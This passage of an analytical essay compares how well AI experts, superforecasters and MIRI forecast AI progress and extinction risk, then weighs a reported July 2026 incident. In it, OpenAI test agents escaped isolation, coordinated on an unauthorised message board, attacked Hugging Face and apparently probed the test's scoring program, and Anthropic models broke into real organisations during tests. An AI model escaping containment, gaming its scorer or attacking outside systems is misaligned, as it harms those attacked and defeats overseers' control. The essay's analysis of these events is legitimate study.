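The experts' advantage disappeared outside AI. The experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the differences between groups of participants were not statistically significant. The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the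 machines captured only 0.01 million.

This suggests that the experts may have done well on AI simply because people who work on a technology expect it to advance quickly. In 2022 that expectation happened to be right about language models and wrong about hydrogen. If so, a forecaster could have matched the AI experts through enthusiasm alone. Four AI questions are too few to show whether the experts' accuracy came from enthusiasm or knowledge.

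Expertise of any kind also added less than one would hope. The experts and superforecasters easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The Institute points out that many of the questions suited such rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal.

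The tournament can't show whether Yudkowsky's forecasts deserve less weight, because its "domain experts" didn't need a deep-learning record. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* drew comments from readers and participants about who the experts were. Analysts had classified them by their publications and work history, so a policy researcher could qualify as well as an engineer. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective-altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Some of the experts who did well on AI may have been more like MIRI's staff than like LeCun.

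The Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts who forecast AI progress. In 2026 the Institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating that progress. This is the same error as in 2022, made by people chosen for their knowledge. Legislators therefore have a reason to be wary when a specialist assures them that AI is decades away from some ability. The finding doesn't show that Yudkowsky would have done better, since he hasn't answered the panel's questions.

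### From benchmarks to extinction

The Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The tournament's organisers had hoped that the best short-range forecasters would agree about the long-range questions, and so show whom to believe about extinction, but those forecasters disagreed.

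The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, changed hardly anyone's mind. The participants who worried most about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

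Karger and colleagues think this pattern fits people who look for evidence to confirm what they already believe, and who do so more freely when no embarrassing result will correct them. Yudkowsky is at risk of this, because his most confident claim is about an event that would leave nobody alive to check it. But the same pattern would appear if the worried participants were right. Someone who thinks AI will be fairly safe until it exceeds human ability, and lethal afterwards, should make ordinary forecasts about 2024 and extraordinary ones about 2100.

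One commenter on the Institute's announcement recalled its earlier finding that the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. When both groups make nearly the same forecast, the outcome is about equally likely under either view (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so even many such questions can't show which side is right.

Short-range accuracy has some value because short-range forecasts can test some steps in the argument for extinction. One step is that AI will improve quickly, and people who expected rapid progress have been more accurate about this than people who didn't. Their record should make a legislator take more seriously the possibility that superintelligence will arrive within her career, but they could still be wrong about the danger.

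A difference between 1% and 6% may also partly reflect how people handle small probabilities. In a survey of the public alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds ("one in so many") estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Institute thought the format would sway experts and superforecasters less, which is likely, but nobody had checked. Karger and colleagues themselves warn that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

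In the tournament, the participants who best predicted what others would say also gave lower probabilities of extinction. The worried group overestimated how worried everyone else was. This may reflect poor judgement about the world too, or they may only have spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 come closer to testing what MIRI has claimed about how AI systems behave. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke out of the test and into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. A separate investigation by METR, which measures what AI systems can do without help, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded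 that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

On one reading, the agents' attack on Hugging Face is what MIRI had been describing for years. They attacked it without being told to, because doing so was useful for something else, which is how instrumental convergence is supposed to work. They pursued a score instead of what the testers wanted. They also escaped an environment their developers thought secure, and Yudkowsky had argued long before deep learning took off that people would find it very hard to contain a clever AI. Months before the attack, Sabien had listed "emergent drives", deception, hacking and "brittle proxies" under MIRI's fundraising appeal as predictions that were already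 coming true.

On the other reading, the claims were so vague that many events would have confirmed them. MIRI did not say which year such an attack would happen, what sort of system would carry it out or how likely it was. If the agents had lied to their testers, copied themselves to another computer or refused to shut down, MIRI's supporters could have claimed that as a success too. If 2026 had passed quietly, they could have said that the systems were still too weak. Barnett and colleagues criticised the book as unfalsifiable, and this reading applies their criticism to the incident that seems to support the book most.

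MIRI also wasn't alone in predicting this behavior. In 2016 Amodei, Christiano and four colleagues, all with more machine-learning experience than Yudkowsky, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper described how a system might earn its reward by exploiting flaws in the way people measure success, called this reward hacking, and proposed experiments on it. The agents' attention to the scoring program fits that paper at least as well as it fits anything by MIRI. Since people with more and less technical experience both made this correct prediction, it can't show which group to trust.

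Some details fit MIRI's story poorly. The agents pursued a goal that was close to what they had been trained for and not especially alien. They left tens of thousands of messages behind, and people found out about the attack within days. MIRI's defenders can correctly say that a cleverer system would have hidden its tracks, but that claim is about a different system.

To see how much the attack should change someone's mind, suppose a legislator considers three views of AI and asks how likely an incident of this kind was under each by the end of 2026.

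| View | Her belief before | Chance of such an incident on this view | Her belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can keep their agents under control | 45% | 5% | 9% |
| Agents will misbehave seriously, but people can correct them | 45% | 40% | 69% |
| Agents will misbehave seriously, and a superintelligence would kill everyone | 10% | 60% | 23% |

After the attack, she has almost no belief left in the first view. Her belief in the book's view more than doubles, but most of the lost belief goes to the middle view, which she already found more plausible and which also predicted trouble. Different numbers would change the result, but only a strange set would bring her anywhere near 95% after one failed containment.

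The gain also depends on the 60%, which MIRI never gave. A critic could fairly say that she made it up in hindsight. Advocates could avoid this by writing down probabilities for the next few years, such as the chance that another company's agents will attack an outside system by the end of 2027, or that such an attack will go undetected for more than a month. Amodei has come closer. His warning about agents taking over the internet has a deadline of September 2027, but it is awkward to score because it was about what the agents would be capable of.
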